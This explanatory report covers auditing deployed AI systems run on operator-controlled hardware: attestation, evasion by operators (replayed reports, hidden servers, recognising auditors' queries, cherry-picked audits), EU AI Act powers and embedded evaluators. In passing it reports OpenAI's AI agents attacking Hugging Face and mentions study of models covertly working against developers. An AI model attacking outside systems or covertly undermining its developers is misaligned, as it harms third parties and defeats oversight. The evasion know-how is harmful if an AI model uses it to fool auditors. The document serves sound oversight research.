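# Third-party auditing of AI systems run by operators who control the hardware

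## What the auditor has to establish, and why control of the hardware matters

In a third-party audit of an AI system, an outside party checks what a company or government says about the AI it runs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that, for the most capable systems, auditors with deep, secure access to non-public information verify developers' claims about safety and security. One such claim is that the AI system in use is the approved version. This would be fairly easy to check on the auditor's own machine. But the machine usually belongs to the party under audit, who can open, alter or replace it, and most of the evidence about the software has to come from that machine.

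An audit involves five parties. The developer trains the model and writes the software around it. The operator runs the system and has physical control of the machines. It may be the developer itself, a cloud company, or anyone who has downloaded a model with public weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model responds). The regulator decides which version may run, and this approved software is an exact set of model weights, code, settings and safeguards. The auditor checks the operator's claims for the regulator, but may also do so for a developer or a large customer. The chip vendor has no direct interest in the approval, but its role is important because it vouches for the evidence that the machines produce.

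Technical documents use other names for these roles. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is the internet standards body's general description of how one computer can prove its state to another. In its terms, the attester is the machine that reports its state, the verifier appraises the report, the relying party acts on the result, and the endorser is the manufacturer that vouches for the machine. Writers on arms control tend to call the operator the prover.

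Suppose a regulator has approved one version of a medical-advice model, and a company runs it on 64 servers with 8 accelerators each (chips built for AI calculation), 512 in all. Such servers are ordinary equipment. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, a post by the developer of the open-weight Kimi models, mentions that two eight-accelerator servers are enough to run the developer's whole set of vendor checks in about 15 hours. The scale is also modest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only activities that occupy thousands of high-end chips for months, and warns that smaller deployments could fall within the error margins of some monitoring methods. A technique that is good enough for a treaty on giant data centres might therefore miss this company's deployment.

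### Four claims that people run together

Before telling the regulator that all is well, the auditor needs four things to be true:

1. This machine has loaded the approved software.
2. The approved software produced the answers that users received.
3. The operator has no other machines running something else.
4. Someone other than the operator can stop the system.

It is tempting to treat evidence for one of these as evidence for the next, and it never is.

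Suppose the company loads the approved version on all 64 servers, and every server reports this. A separate program receives the patients' questions, though, and at busy hours it forwards a third of them to a cheaper model rented from another firm. The answers to those questions then come from an unapproved model, even though the servers' reports are accurate.

Something close to this may already happen in commerce. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. The study tested 24 combinations of service and model with a fingerprinting method, which compares a model's answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24, the fingerprint indicated a different model from the one being sold. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service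 and about 37% through the three resellers, yet the fingerprint on all three matched Gemini-2.5-flash. Either the test missed a substitution or something other than the model had changed. Zhang and colleagues draw no conclusion about the cause or the sellers' intent. The result suggests that an auditor needs to check more than the model's name.

Now suppose that every answer to patients does come from the approved software, but the company also keeps a 65th server in another building, where it runs a copy of the model without its safeguards for a private client. Testing the public service would not reveal this server. Baker and colleagues make the same point about larger systems, arguing that checks on public products would miss a disinformation operation or a cyberattack that uses AI privately.

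Finally, suppose that the auditor has accounted for all 512 accelerators and there is no 65th server. Doctors then discover that the approved version gives dangerous doses for small children, and the regulator withdraws its approval, but the company keeps running it. The regulator cannot stop the chips just because the auditor knows where they are, and a remote "off" command is no help if the company can unplug the network cable. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that stop by default. Thousands of small security blocks inside each chip would individually check for an up-to-date authorisation, so the chip would stop if the regulator did not issue a new one. The auditor would still not learn from such a chip what it ran while its authorisation was valid. Baker and colleagues treat verification and enforcement as separate jobs, and point to the International Atomic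 Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites but mostly refers apparent violations to states for action.

### The cryptography, as far as an audit needs it

An operator's own records cannot settle even the claim about what a machine has loaded. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, describes the problem with self-reports: "the witness is also the suspect". *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the security features of AMD's server processors, lists what someone in the operator's position could do if the hardware gave no signed evidence: run the work unprotected while claiming otherwise, change the code before loading it, or run a different program that passes for the real one. Signing the records in software doesn't fix this, because a signed log proves only that it came from a program holding a certain key, not what that program was.

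The solution starts with the hash, a short digital fingerprint of a file. A hash function turns a file of any size into a string of fixed length, 256 bits for the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. An auditor can therefore compare two copies of an enormous model by comparing two strings of 64 characters. The hash of the software a machine has loaded is called the measurement, and the hash the approved software should produce is called the reference value. If they match, the measured files are identical to the approved ones.

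A match is useful only if the reference value is correct. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a proposal for proving that a given model did a given computation, relies on a commitment, a published value that fixes hidden data so that nobody can swap it later unnoticed. The paper notes that a commitment binds particular weights, "not a marketing name". If the operator also registers the reference value, someone else has to confirm that it belongs to the right model.

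A digital signature uses a pair of keys, one secret and one public. Only the secret key can produce a valid signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can check it. A chip built for attestation signs reports about the machine with a secret key called the attestation key. The auditor still has to know that the matching public key belongs to a real chip and not to a program on somebody's laptop, so the chip's vendor issues certificates, which are signed statements of who holds which key. Typically the vendor's root key signs a certificate for an intermediate key, which signs one for the chip's key. The auditor stores only the vendor's root public key and uses it to check this certificate chain down to the chip's key.

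The chain proves that the chip is genuine, but not that it is one of the 512. A report from a genuine chip somewhere else would carry an equally valid signature. Birkholz and colleagues give an everyday example of a firm that checks laptops before they join its network and may not want to admit every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer.

A truthful report can also be out of date. The company could run the approved software on Monday, save the signed report, load something else on Tuesday and send Monday's report on request. To prevent this, the auditor sends a nonce, an unpredictable number used once, and the chip includes it in what it signs. The signature must then be newer than the request, but the measurement may still be older. Birkholz and colleagues note that a machine may record values at start-up and sign them much later, so the report might not show a change made in between.

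The remaining piece is the hardware root of trust, which the auditor accepts on the vendor's word. Each layer of software on a machine can measure the next before starting it, but nothing measures the root of trust, because it starts first. It is usually a small piece of code fixed in the chip, together with the circuits that guard the key.

Put together, and leaving the full protocol aside, a report that also covers an answer has the form

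report = Sign(*k*; *m*, *n*, H(*x*, *r*)),

where *k* is the attestation key, *m* the measurement, *n* the nonce, and H(*x*, *r*) the hash of a question *x* and its answer *r*. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) uses a hash of this kind to tie a particular output to a measured program, which is how hardware evidence can begin to reach the claim about users' answers. Sokolov tried a similar construction in four cases. A report with the right measurement and a fresh nonce passed. One with a changed value standing in for a swapped model failed the comparison, a replayed report failed on its nonce, and a forged record attached to a valid report failed as well. Software imitated the security chip in this experiment, so it shows that the logic works and leaves untouched the question of whether an operator could defeat a real chip.

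### What possession of the machine changes

All of this depends on the attestation key staying inside the chip. An operator who obtained a copy could sign any measurement with any nonce, and the signatures would pass the auditor's checks every time without the operator having to break the cryptography.

Birkholz and colleagues write that, in many uses, the owner of a device must not be able to extract its keys or modify the part that does the measuring. They add that physical possession makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier might trust a device on its own premises but not one that belongs to somebody else. A firm checking its own laptops can follow that advice, but an auditor can't, because the machines under audit belong to the operator, who has years to work on them and can buy spare chips to practise on.

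*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, found that the commercial versions of these security features are typically not built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. It suggested tamper-evident hardware, on which interference leaves permanent marks, as a next step. That could be enough where inspectors visit occasionally. Tamper-resistant hardware, which is hard to alter, would reduce the need for visits. With either kind, the auditor relies on the vendor, and Sokolov concedes that hardware attestation changes where trust is placed but does not remove the need for it.

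### Three kinds of operator

How much any of this matters depends on what the operator wants and what it can afford.

The mildest case is an operator that cuts costs. The medical company might save money by serving a smaller model at peak times or running the approved one at lower numerical precision. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a method for auditing such operators, assumes that they are "rational and economically motivated" and that a dishonest one misbehaves on at least 10% of queries. Misbehavior that frequent is easy to detect. If each check is reliable, checking 44 randomly chosen queries has about a 99% chance of catching a bad one, since 1 − 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.99. Cost-cutters vary in skill. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) considers a range of them, from those that swap the model and ignore audits to those that try to imitate the genuine model's answers. But none will spend more on deceiving the auditor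 than the deception saves. Many mismatches are unintentional. Kimi found widespread differences between its official service and outside operators of its models, and traced a significant portion of the anomalies users reported to wrong settings.

An operator hiding a violation is a different problem. For example, a company may have removed a safeguard that was driving away customers, and would lose its licence if this came out. It has skilled engineers and is no longer trying to save on computing, so it can keep the approved software running for the auditor's benefit. *VET Your Agent* (2025) addresses a host like this, one that may replace models, tamper with inputs, invent or suppress outputs, and disclose only the results that suit it. Sampling is much weaker against such an operator. If the company misbehaves on one query in 10,000, the auditor needs about 46,000 checks for the same 99%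 chance of catching it, and if it misbehaves only on the 65th server, no number of checks on the other 64 will detect it. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much deception they can rule out. They say that level 2, a near-term goal for leading developers, would confirm that the examined system is the deployed one but could miss long-running concealment and undisclosed "shadow" systems.

The hardest operator to audit is a state. The company might belong to a health ministry, with the security services behind it. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes the worst case, in which a government colludes with all its domestic companies. Such an operator can secretly rehearse attacks on replicas of the auditor's equipment and use only those that work. It may also be able to interfere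 with the supply of chips or put pressure on the vendor, so a check that was adequate for the cost-cutter can fail. A validly signed report is good evidence when breaking into a chip would cost a company more than a cheaper model saves, but it may prove very little when a state can get the vendor's help. Cankaya therefore wants physical monitoring of the site and several independent devices in place of one trusted chip. Brundage and colleagues reserve their level 4 for such opponents, and in January 2026 they judged that level infeasible with the technology of the time.

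States can still be deterred. Cankaya borrows a rule from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell that cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. If the smaller model saves the medical company $1 million a year and exposure would cost it $20 million (invented figures again), any detection chance above 5% is enough. A state that expects a strategic advantage has far more to gain, so deterring it takes a much higher chance of detection or a much larger loss from exposure. The rule applies only to an operator that wants to keep its cheating secret, because one that is ready to break the agreement openly can turn the auditors away.

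## Getting the authority and access to check

An operator that can lawfully refuse an audit can hide what it is doing without tampering with its machines. So before any technical check, the auditor of the medical company needs the power to demand evidence, such as deployment records and server settings. It also needs access to the servers and to the staff, who are the most likely to know about the 65th server, and the freedom to report what it finds. Refusing must hurt the company more than disclosing the truth would, or the company will refuse when it has something to hide.

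### What the European Commission can demand

The most developed legal powers of this kind are in the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. *Article 91* allows it to ask a model's provider for the documentation the Act requires and anything else it needs to assess compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the enforcement system. But this power alone gives the Commission only what the provider reports about itself.

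The European Commission's text of *Article 92* goes further and lets the Commission evaluate a model if the documents were insufficient or if it wants to investigate a "systemic risk" (a large-scale danger from the most capable models), in particular after an alert from its scientific panel. Neither ground provides for routine spot checks, though the second is broad. The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate the model, and may request access through an API (the interface other programs use to query a model) or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

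The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies what access can cover. It may include the model weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model. Evaluators may inspect and even modify the system's state while they interact with it, and they may get any level of access that the provider gives its own employees. The Commission can set minimum speeds so that the provider can't severely slow the evaluation. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would track the evaluators, which makes it harder for the provider to learn what they tested.

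Access to the hosting infrastructure matters most here, since it could let an expert check which weights a working server has loaded. But the AI Act provides no way to establish that the servers the provider shows are the only ones. It also gives officials no right to enter a building, seal a server room or question staff. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, does let the Commission inspect the premises of very large online platforms. Under the AI Act, the Commission sends a decision with a deadline and the provider arranges the access, which gives a dishonest provider some time to hide evidence.

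These articles leave a bigger gap for an audit of the medical company. They bind a model's provider, meaning the firm that puts it on the market, and a company that runs somebody else's open-weight model is not normally its provider. The Commission could get the original weights from the developer, which would help work out what the 64 servers should contain. To inspect the servers themselves, an authority would need another power, such as those the Act gives national regulators over high-risk systems.

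If an evaluation raises serious concerns, *Article 93* lets the European Commission request measures to reduce the risk, up to withdrawal of the model. *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a provider with a turnover of €20 billion would face at most €600 million. The cap is the same for refusing access as for breaking the underlying rules, so a provider can't count on a smaller fine by keeping evaluators out. It might still prefer the fine if it expected the findings to cost it far more in lawsuits and lost customers.

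The independent experts report to the Commission and must keep business secrets confidential, so they are not generally free to publish their findings. In judging their independence, the Commission must consider any contract they have had with the provider, or with another provider, over at least the previous 12 months. This could count against some of the best-qualified candidates, who already work inside the laboratories under contract.

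### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, after OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards for what these embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

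Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had begun to receive such access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits, although Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details, after an internal review, when the stakes justify it.

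METR may publish its views on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal the redacted material, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains. These are the best terms Anthropic offers. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit on the lowest of the company's three tiers, needs approval before it publishes anything.

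METR's earlier work shows why an outsider should see more than the public documents. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a private version that gave a central estimate just under two and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement wasn't false, but only someone with the private version could see how close the estimate was to two.

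OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors have separate terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one set in detail, and the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo Research's. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* summarises what each group will study. Much of that work concerns alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend.

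| Assessor | What it examines | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two public reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently |
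| Transluce (six weeks) | OpenAI's own tests of alignment after the main stage of training | Transluce has editorial control. OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can publish nothing about models used only inside the company |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Public reporting, subject to OpenAI's usual redactions |
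| Goodfire | Training runs, which it analyses by looking at the models' internal workings | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with findings also published |

OpenAI told Reuters that it usually redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, carried by The Indian Express). The same report mentions a contract that barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Transluce has negotiated a partial workaround, under which a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its unredacted findings.

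Critics have focused on how much less access this is than an employee would have, and Transluce itself writes that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

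Auditors can be short of time as well as permission. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

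On the published terms, none of these evaluators can verify what the companies have deployed. OpenAI describes its first assessments as covering models "during training and internal use", which leaves out the public service. METR's team at Anthropic comes closest, since it can look at internal systems and ask engineers what is running. That would probably expose a careless discrepancy, but the evidence would still be the company's own records and its employees' statements. The announced terms include no provision for inspecting production servers, and without customer data the team can't compare the answers users received with what the approved model would have produced. Anthropic's models also run in cloud companies' data centres, and METR's agreement with Anthropic doesn't by itself give the team access to those.

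OpenAI says assessors can receive checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) and source code where their work requires it. An assessor who had both could compute an independent reference value, which is one part of an audit.

### How casinos do it

Gambling regulators have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. A slot machine is a computer with an approved program, and the business that houses it earns more if the machine pays out less. In the late 1980s, Nevada investigators found that American Coin, a company that ran video poker machines around Las Vegas, had rigged machines to withhold top jackpots.

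The regulators' main advantage is legal. Nevada's Gaming Control Act lets state agents inspect a casino's premises and equipment, demand its records and seize a machine on the spot. A casino that refuses risks losing its licence and therefore its whole business. The AI Act's request with a deadline is mild by comparison, and the evaluators at the AI laboratories cannot compel anything.

Before a machine reaches the casino, its manufacturer submits the program to a laboratory, which tests it and records a hash of each critical file. The regulator approves that exact version. Once the machine is on the casino floor, an inspector can check whether its critical files match the recorded hashes. GLI-11, a standard written by the testing company Gaming Laboratories International and used by many regulators, requires every machine to allow this kind of independent check. The inspector may connect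 a device to a port on the machine, or remove the storage chip or drive and read it on separate equipment.

Removal gives the better evidence because the measurement doesn't rely on the suspect machine. If the machine calculates its own hash and reports it through a port, an altered program might report the approved program's hash instead of its own. After the check, inspectors in some jurisdictions put numbered security tape over the storage or the circuit board so that later visitors can see whether anyone has opened it. Many regulators also check the program again after an unusually large jackpot.

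Much of this would also work for the medical company. A regulator could make inspection a condition of the company's licence, hold the list of approved hashes itself and send inspectors unannounced. Hashing a one-terabyte model at one gigabyte a second takes about 17 minutes, so reading the files is feasible.

The weights on a server's drive may not be the ones answering patients. The server copies a model from storage into its accelerators' memory, and it can load a different one over the network a minute after the inspector leaves. An inspector can't remove that memory and read it elsewhere, as they could with a slot machine's chip, because its contents vanish without power. Sealing the server with tape won't help if the operator can change the software without opening the case. A slot machine also runs much the same program for years, whereas an AI company may change its model, settings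 or safeguards every week.

Auditors can also misuse their access. Ronald Harris, a computer specialist at the Nevada Gaming Control Board, used his to rig slot machines in the early 1990s. An AI auditor with approved weights and inspection tools would be in a similar position of trust, so somebody would have to check its work as well.

### Software numbers in cars

Cars are closer to AI services in that their software changes after approval. Under UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, the manufacturer assigns the approved software a separate identification number for each set of technical rules it affects, such as Regulation 79 on steering. If an update changes the steering in a way that requires a new or extended approval, the manufacturer must change the steering number. An update to the music player would not change it.

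An inspector can read the number through the car's standard diagnostic port. The manufacturer keeps a register of the software versions that the number covers, with data, such as hashes, for checking their integrity. Officials also examine the manufacturer's procedures for managing updates and certify them for up to three years, so they don't have to test every update to every model.

An AI regulator could borrow this division of labour. It might require a new approval when an operator changes the weights or removes a safeguard, but not when it changes the colour of a button. Deciding which changes matter would be difficult. Engineers can usually tell whether a music player affects the steering, but a small edit to a language model's instructions can alter its answers on subjects the edit doesn't mention. The arrangement also relies on the manufacturer to classify its updates honestly.

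The number itself is weak evidence. It is a label the manufacturer chose, and unlike a hash, it doesn't change automatically when the software does. The regulation requires manufacturers to protect it against unauthorised modification, but a car with altered software could still display the old number. The model name and version that an AI service gives on request are similarly weak evidence for an auditor.

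### A product that recognised the test

Even if the hash matches and the operator has swapped nothing, the approved software may behave differently when somebody is testing it, as the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did.

American regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds. For a 2014 study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, researchers from West Virginia University put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Two were Volkswagens, and on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, although both passed in the laboratory.

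Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software fix. California's regulator tested them again and found that emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted what it had done only after the regulator and the US Environmental Protection Agency made clear in 2015 that they would not approve its 2016 diesels until it explained the results. Its software used signals such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure to recognise an official test, and turned the emissions controls fully on only during one. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. About 11 million vehicles worldwide contained the software.

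A hash check would not have caught Volkswagen's emissions cheating, because the same software ran in the laboratory and on the road, and it already contained the deception when regulators approved it. American rules required manufacturers to disclose features that reduce the effect of emissions controls, but Volkswagen concealed this one. An AI regulator could similarly require an operator to disclose every condition under which its system changes models or relaxes a safeguard. That would cover ordinary code, which an expert can read, but not behavior the model learned in training, since nobody can reliably find it by reading billions of weights.

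An AI auditor can do the equivalent of a road test by opening accounts under ordinary names and asking the kinds of questions that patients ask, instead of sending a well-known set of test questions from an official address. Keeping the questions secret also helps, because it stops the developer from preparing for particular ones. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind staff on an arrangement under which Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Secrecy doesn't by itself show that the model being tested is the one the public gets.

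The AI auditor also has a harder job than the researchers in West Virginia, because Volkswagen could not watch what they did with a car once they had it. An AI operator receives every question on its own machines, along with the account name, the payment details and the time. It can judge with each question whether the sender looks like an auditor, and revise that guess as it learns more. Cheating software also stays in the car, where investigators can examine it, while an AI operator can delete the unapproved model and leave only the approved one on its servers.

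## Defining the approved software so that it can be recognised

An auditor with access to the medical company's servers still needs an exact definition of the approved software to compare with what is running on them. The model's name usually refers only to the weights, but the answers patients receive also depend on the number format used to store the weights, the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation), the safety filters, the serving code that runs the model, and the drivers and firmware. If the regulator leaves one of these out of the approval, the company can change it and still truthfully say that it runs the approved model.

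### What can change while the name stays the same

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that accidentally made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025, while the models kept their names. One fault sent requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, rising to 16% in the worst hour after a routine change to how the company spread work across its servers. An approval that covered the servers but not the router, the program that distributes requests among them, would miss a fault like this.

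Another fault involved the compiler, which translates the model's code into instructions for a chip. Some steps compared probabilities at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit, so the system sometimes dropped the most likely next word. When engineers fixed this, they removed an old workaround and exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely words. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together). The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and Anthropic's own evaluations didn't detect the problem.

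An auditor can't hash a batch size that varies with demand, so the approval should state the range of sizes the regulator tested. It should also name the type of chip, because the compiler bug arose on Google's TPUs, one of three chip families that Anthropic uses.

The system prompt and settings can matter as much as the code. In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, that limited the length of the model's messages. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, weeks of internal testing found no harm, but two models later scored 3% lower on one evaluation in a broader set. In March, the company had also reduced the default amount of reasoning, and users complained that the tool seemed less intelligent. Neither change affected the system that runs the models, so an auditor who checked only the weights and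 the servers would have found nothing wrong.

Operators often quantise a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits per number to save memory. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested Meta's Llama-3.1-8B in 16-bit and 4-bit form. The 16-bit version scored 58.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and three runs of the 4-bit version scored between 48.6% and 52.6%. Precision may not explain the whole gap, because the runs also differed in how much text the model could process at once. The 16-bit version gave toxic answers in 2.6% of cases and the 4-bit runs in 1.7% to 2.4%. With 500 prompts per benchmark, that is 13 toxic answers for the 16-bit version and at most 12 for any 4-bit run, too few to show a small difference in safety.

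A safety filter is often a separate program that scores each question or answer and blocks those above a threshold. If the medical company raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, the filter would let through more answers containing dangerous dosing advice, even though the model's weights hadn't changed. Drivers and firmware help carry out the model's arithmetic, and a security flaw in them can also make the machine's reports about everything else unreliable.

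### From a list of parts to a set of hashes

For the medical company, the regulator's record might look like this:

| Part | What the approval fixes | Who can compute the reference value |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The exact files, in the number format that the company will serve | Anyone, because this model's weights are public |
| System prompt and settings | The full text, a list of the parts that may vary (such as the date), and limits on each setting | The regulator, from its own copy |
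| Safety filter | The program, any model inside it and the blocking threshold | Only the supplier, if the code is secret |
| Serving code | The server program, its libraries, the compiler and the router | Anyone, if the code is open and the build is reproducible |
| Drivers and firmware | The permitted versions for each type of chip | Usually the chip vendor |

Separate hashes are more practical than one hash of everything, which would make a driver patch look the same as a new model.

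The weights are the easy part to define, since the auditor can download the files and hash them. The regulator just has to hash the version that the company will serve, because a 4-bit copy has a different hash from the 16-bit original.

Code is harder, because experts review source code but machines run the compiled program. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, attackers broke into the company's build server and added malicious code to its updates. *Attestable builds* (Hugenroth, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the source code stayed clean, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack. To address this, the auditor can compile the reviewed source code and use the hash of the result as the reference value. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source, compiler and settings always produce exactly the same file. Even a time of day recorded in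 the program is enough to change the hash.

Few developers publish enough for outsiders to reproduce their software. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) examined 115 deployments of trusted execution environments (TEEs), which are hardware-isolated areas meant to protect code and data from the rest of the machine, including its administrator. The software included databases, web servers and payment networks. In 88 cases, the developers had not published both the source code and a reference to compare it with. The researchers reproduced seven of the other 27 from public instructions and three more with the developers' help. They could not reproduce the remaining 105, about 91% of the total.

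Many of the causes they found were mundane. They could reproduce one Microsoft framework only after its developers told them the folder path used for the build. Another project's instructions named one operating system, but its official release was built on a different one. Every build of the TEE versions of the MongoDB database and the Nginx web server puts a new certificate inside the program, so no two builds can match.

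Build systems designed for reproducibility help. Three of the seven non-academic projects that used them succeeded, compared with three of the 57 that had no identifiable build system. But only one of the 12 developers Wilde and colleagues interviewed described reproducibility as a priority. A regulator could probably change that by refusing to approve software that nobody else can rebuild.

### When the auditor can't see the code

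Suppose the company buys its safety filter from a supplier that keeps the code secret, and the servers report the same hash that the supplier gave the auditor. The auditor then knows only that "something with this digest is running" (Imamura 2026, *Attestable Audit*). The filter might contain a rule that switches it off for certain clients, and a hash check wouldn't reveal this, as with Volkswagen's software.

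In 2004, Sadeghi and Stüble argued in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* that people who check a machine rarely care about its exact configuration. They want to know whether it has some property, such as keeping programs separate from one another, which a hash of the configuration doesn't show. Nobody can analyse every possible configuration, so in practice a checker would accept a few mainstream ones and shut out alternatives such as Linux. The paper proposed that trusted third parties evaluate configurations and certify their properties.

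The regulator could do this by sending an expert to read the filter's source code under a confidentiality agreement. It would still need evidence that the installed program came from that code, which an attestable build provides. In Hugenroth and colleagues' version, a TEE starts from a public machine image, downloads the source code and records its hash before any of the project's own build instructions run. It then compiles the program inside a sandbox, and the hardware signs a certificate covering the machine image, the source hash and the finished program. The auditor can check the certificate without repeating the build or seeing the code.

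This added 42 seconds of start-up time and about 14% to build times, or up to 68% with stricter sandboxes. It worked on large projects such as the Clang compiler without changes to them. By comparison, the Debian operating system took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image. But the method requires the auditor to trust the hardware vendor, which a reproducible build doesn't. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) explores replacing that trust with a mathematical proof that a particular compiler turned particular source code into a particular program. Imamura considers such proofs too computationally demanding for a full software build.

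### Chaining a build to an audit

An attestable build shows where a program came from, but not whether the source code is any good. Imamura's design, published in October 2026, adds an "attestable audit", in which a TEE runs automated tests on the secret source code and signs the results. For the medical company's filter, it would work as follows:

1. The supplier puts its source code *S* and build settings *C* into a build tool inside a TEE. The tool compiles the program and computes its measurement *m*. The TEE signs a certificate that contains the build tool's own measurement and H(H(*S*), H(*C*), *m*), where H is a hash function.
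2. The supplier puts the same *S* and *C* into an audit tool inside a TEE, along with public test settings *T* and any private supporting material *X*, such as a mathematical proof about the code. The tool runs the tests and produces verdicts *V*. The TEE signs a second certificate, containing the audit tool's measurement and H(H(*S*), H(*C*), H(*X*), *T*, *V*).
3. The company installs the program, and its server sends the auditor a signed report of what it has loaded.
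4. The auditor works out the correct measurements of the build tool and the audit tool from their public releases, and checks that the certificates contain them and carry valid hardware signatures.
5. The auditor checks that H(*S*) and H(*C*) are the same in both certificates, and that *m* in the build certificate equals the measurement reported by the server.

The supplier also sends the values inside each outer hash so that the auditor can recompute it. Most of these values are hashes, so the auditor learns the test settings and verdicts but not the code. If the supplier submitted a clean version for audit but built a different one, the source hashes would differ. If the company installed some other program, that program's measurement would not equal *m*.

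Some tests support stronger verdicts than others. A formal proof can establish, under stated assumptions, that the code has some property. Fuzzing feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs, and a pass shows only that the tool detected no failures on those inputs.

Imamura's prototype implements only one step of the design. It checks a Python script's syntax and scans the script with Bandit, an existing security tool, inside an Intel SGX TEE. It then produces a signed report containing the verdicts and the script's hash. It doesn't include a build tool or perform the final comparison.

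The supplier can also run many audits and show the auditor only the favourable ones, as Imamura acknowledges. If a randomised test misses a fault half the time, a supplier that runs it five times has about a 97% chance of at least one clean result, since 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97. Imamura proposes that whoever relies on the certificates should prescribe the test settings. The regulator might also have to require a public record of every attempt, because prescribed settings alone wouldn't stop a supplier from repeating a randomised test until it passed.

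The design also depends on the build and audit tools being trustworthy. A malicious compiler can insert a back door into a program whose source code is clean, and the certificate would still correctly record that this compiler built it. Imamura therefore requires both tools to be open to public inspection, and wants a neutral party to host them. *Kettle* (2026), another attestable build system, goes further by making each release of its own build tool reproducible. Making a build reproducible is still hard, but this approach requires it for one shared tool instead of every supplier's program.

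If the filter loads a library from the server when it starts, the company could replace that library without changing the filter's measurement, so the regulator's record should list such libraries separately.

### Attesting tests of the model

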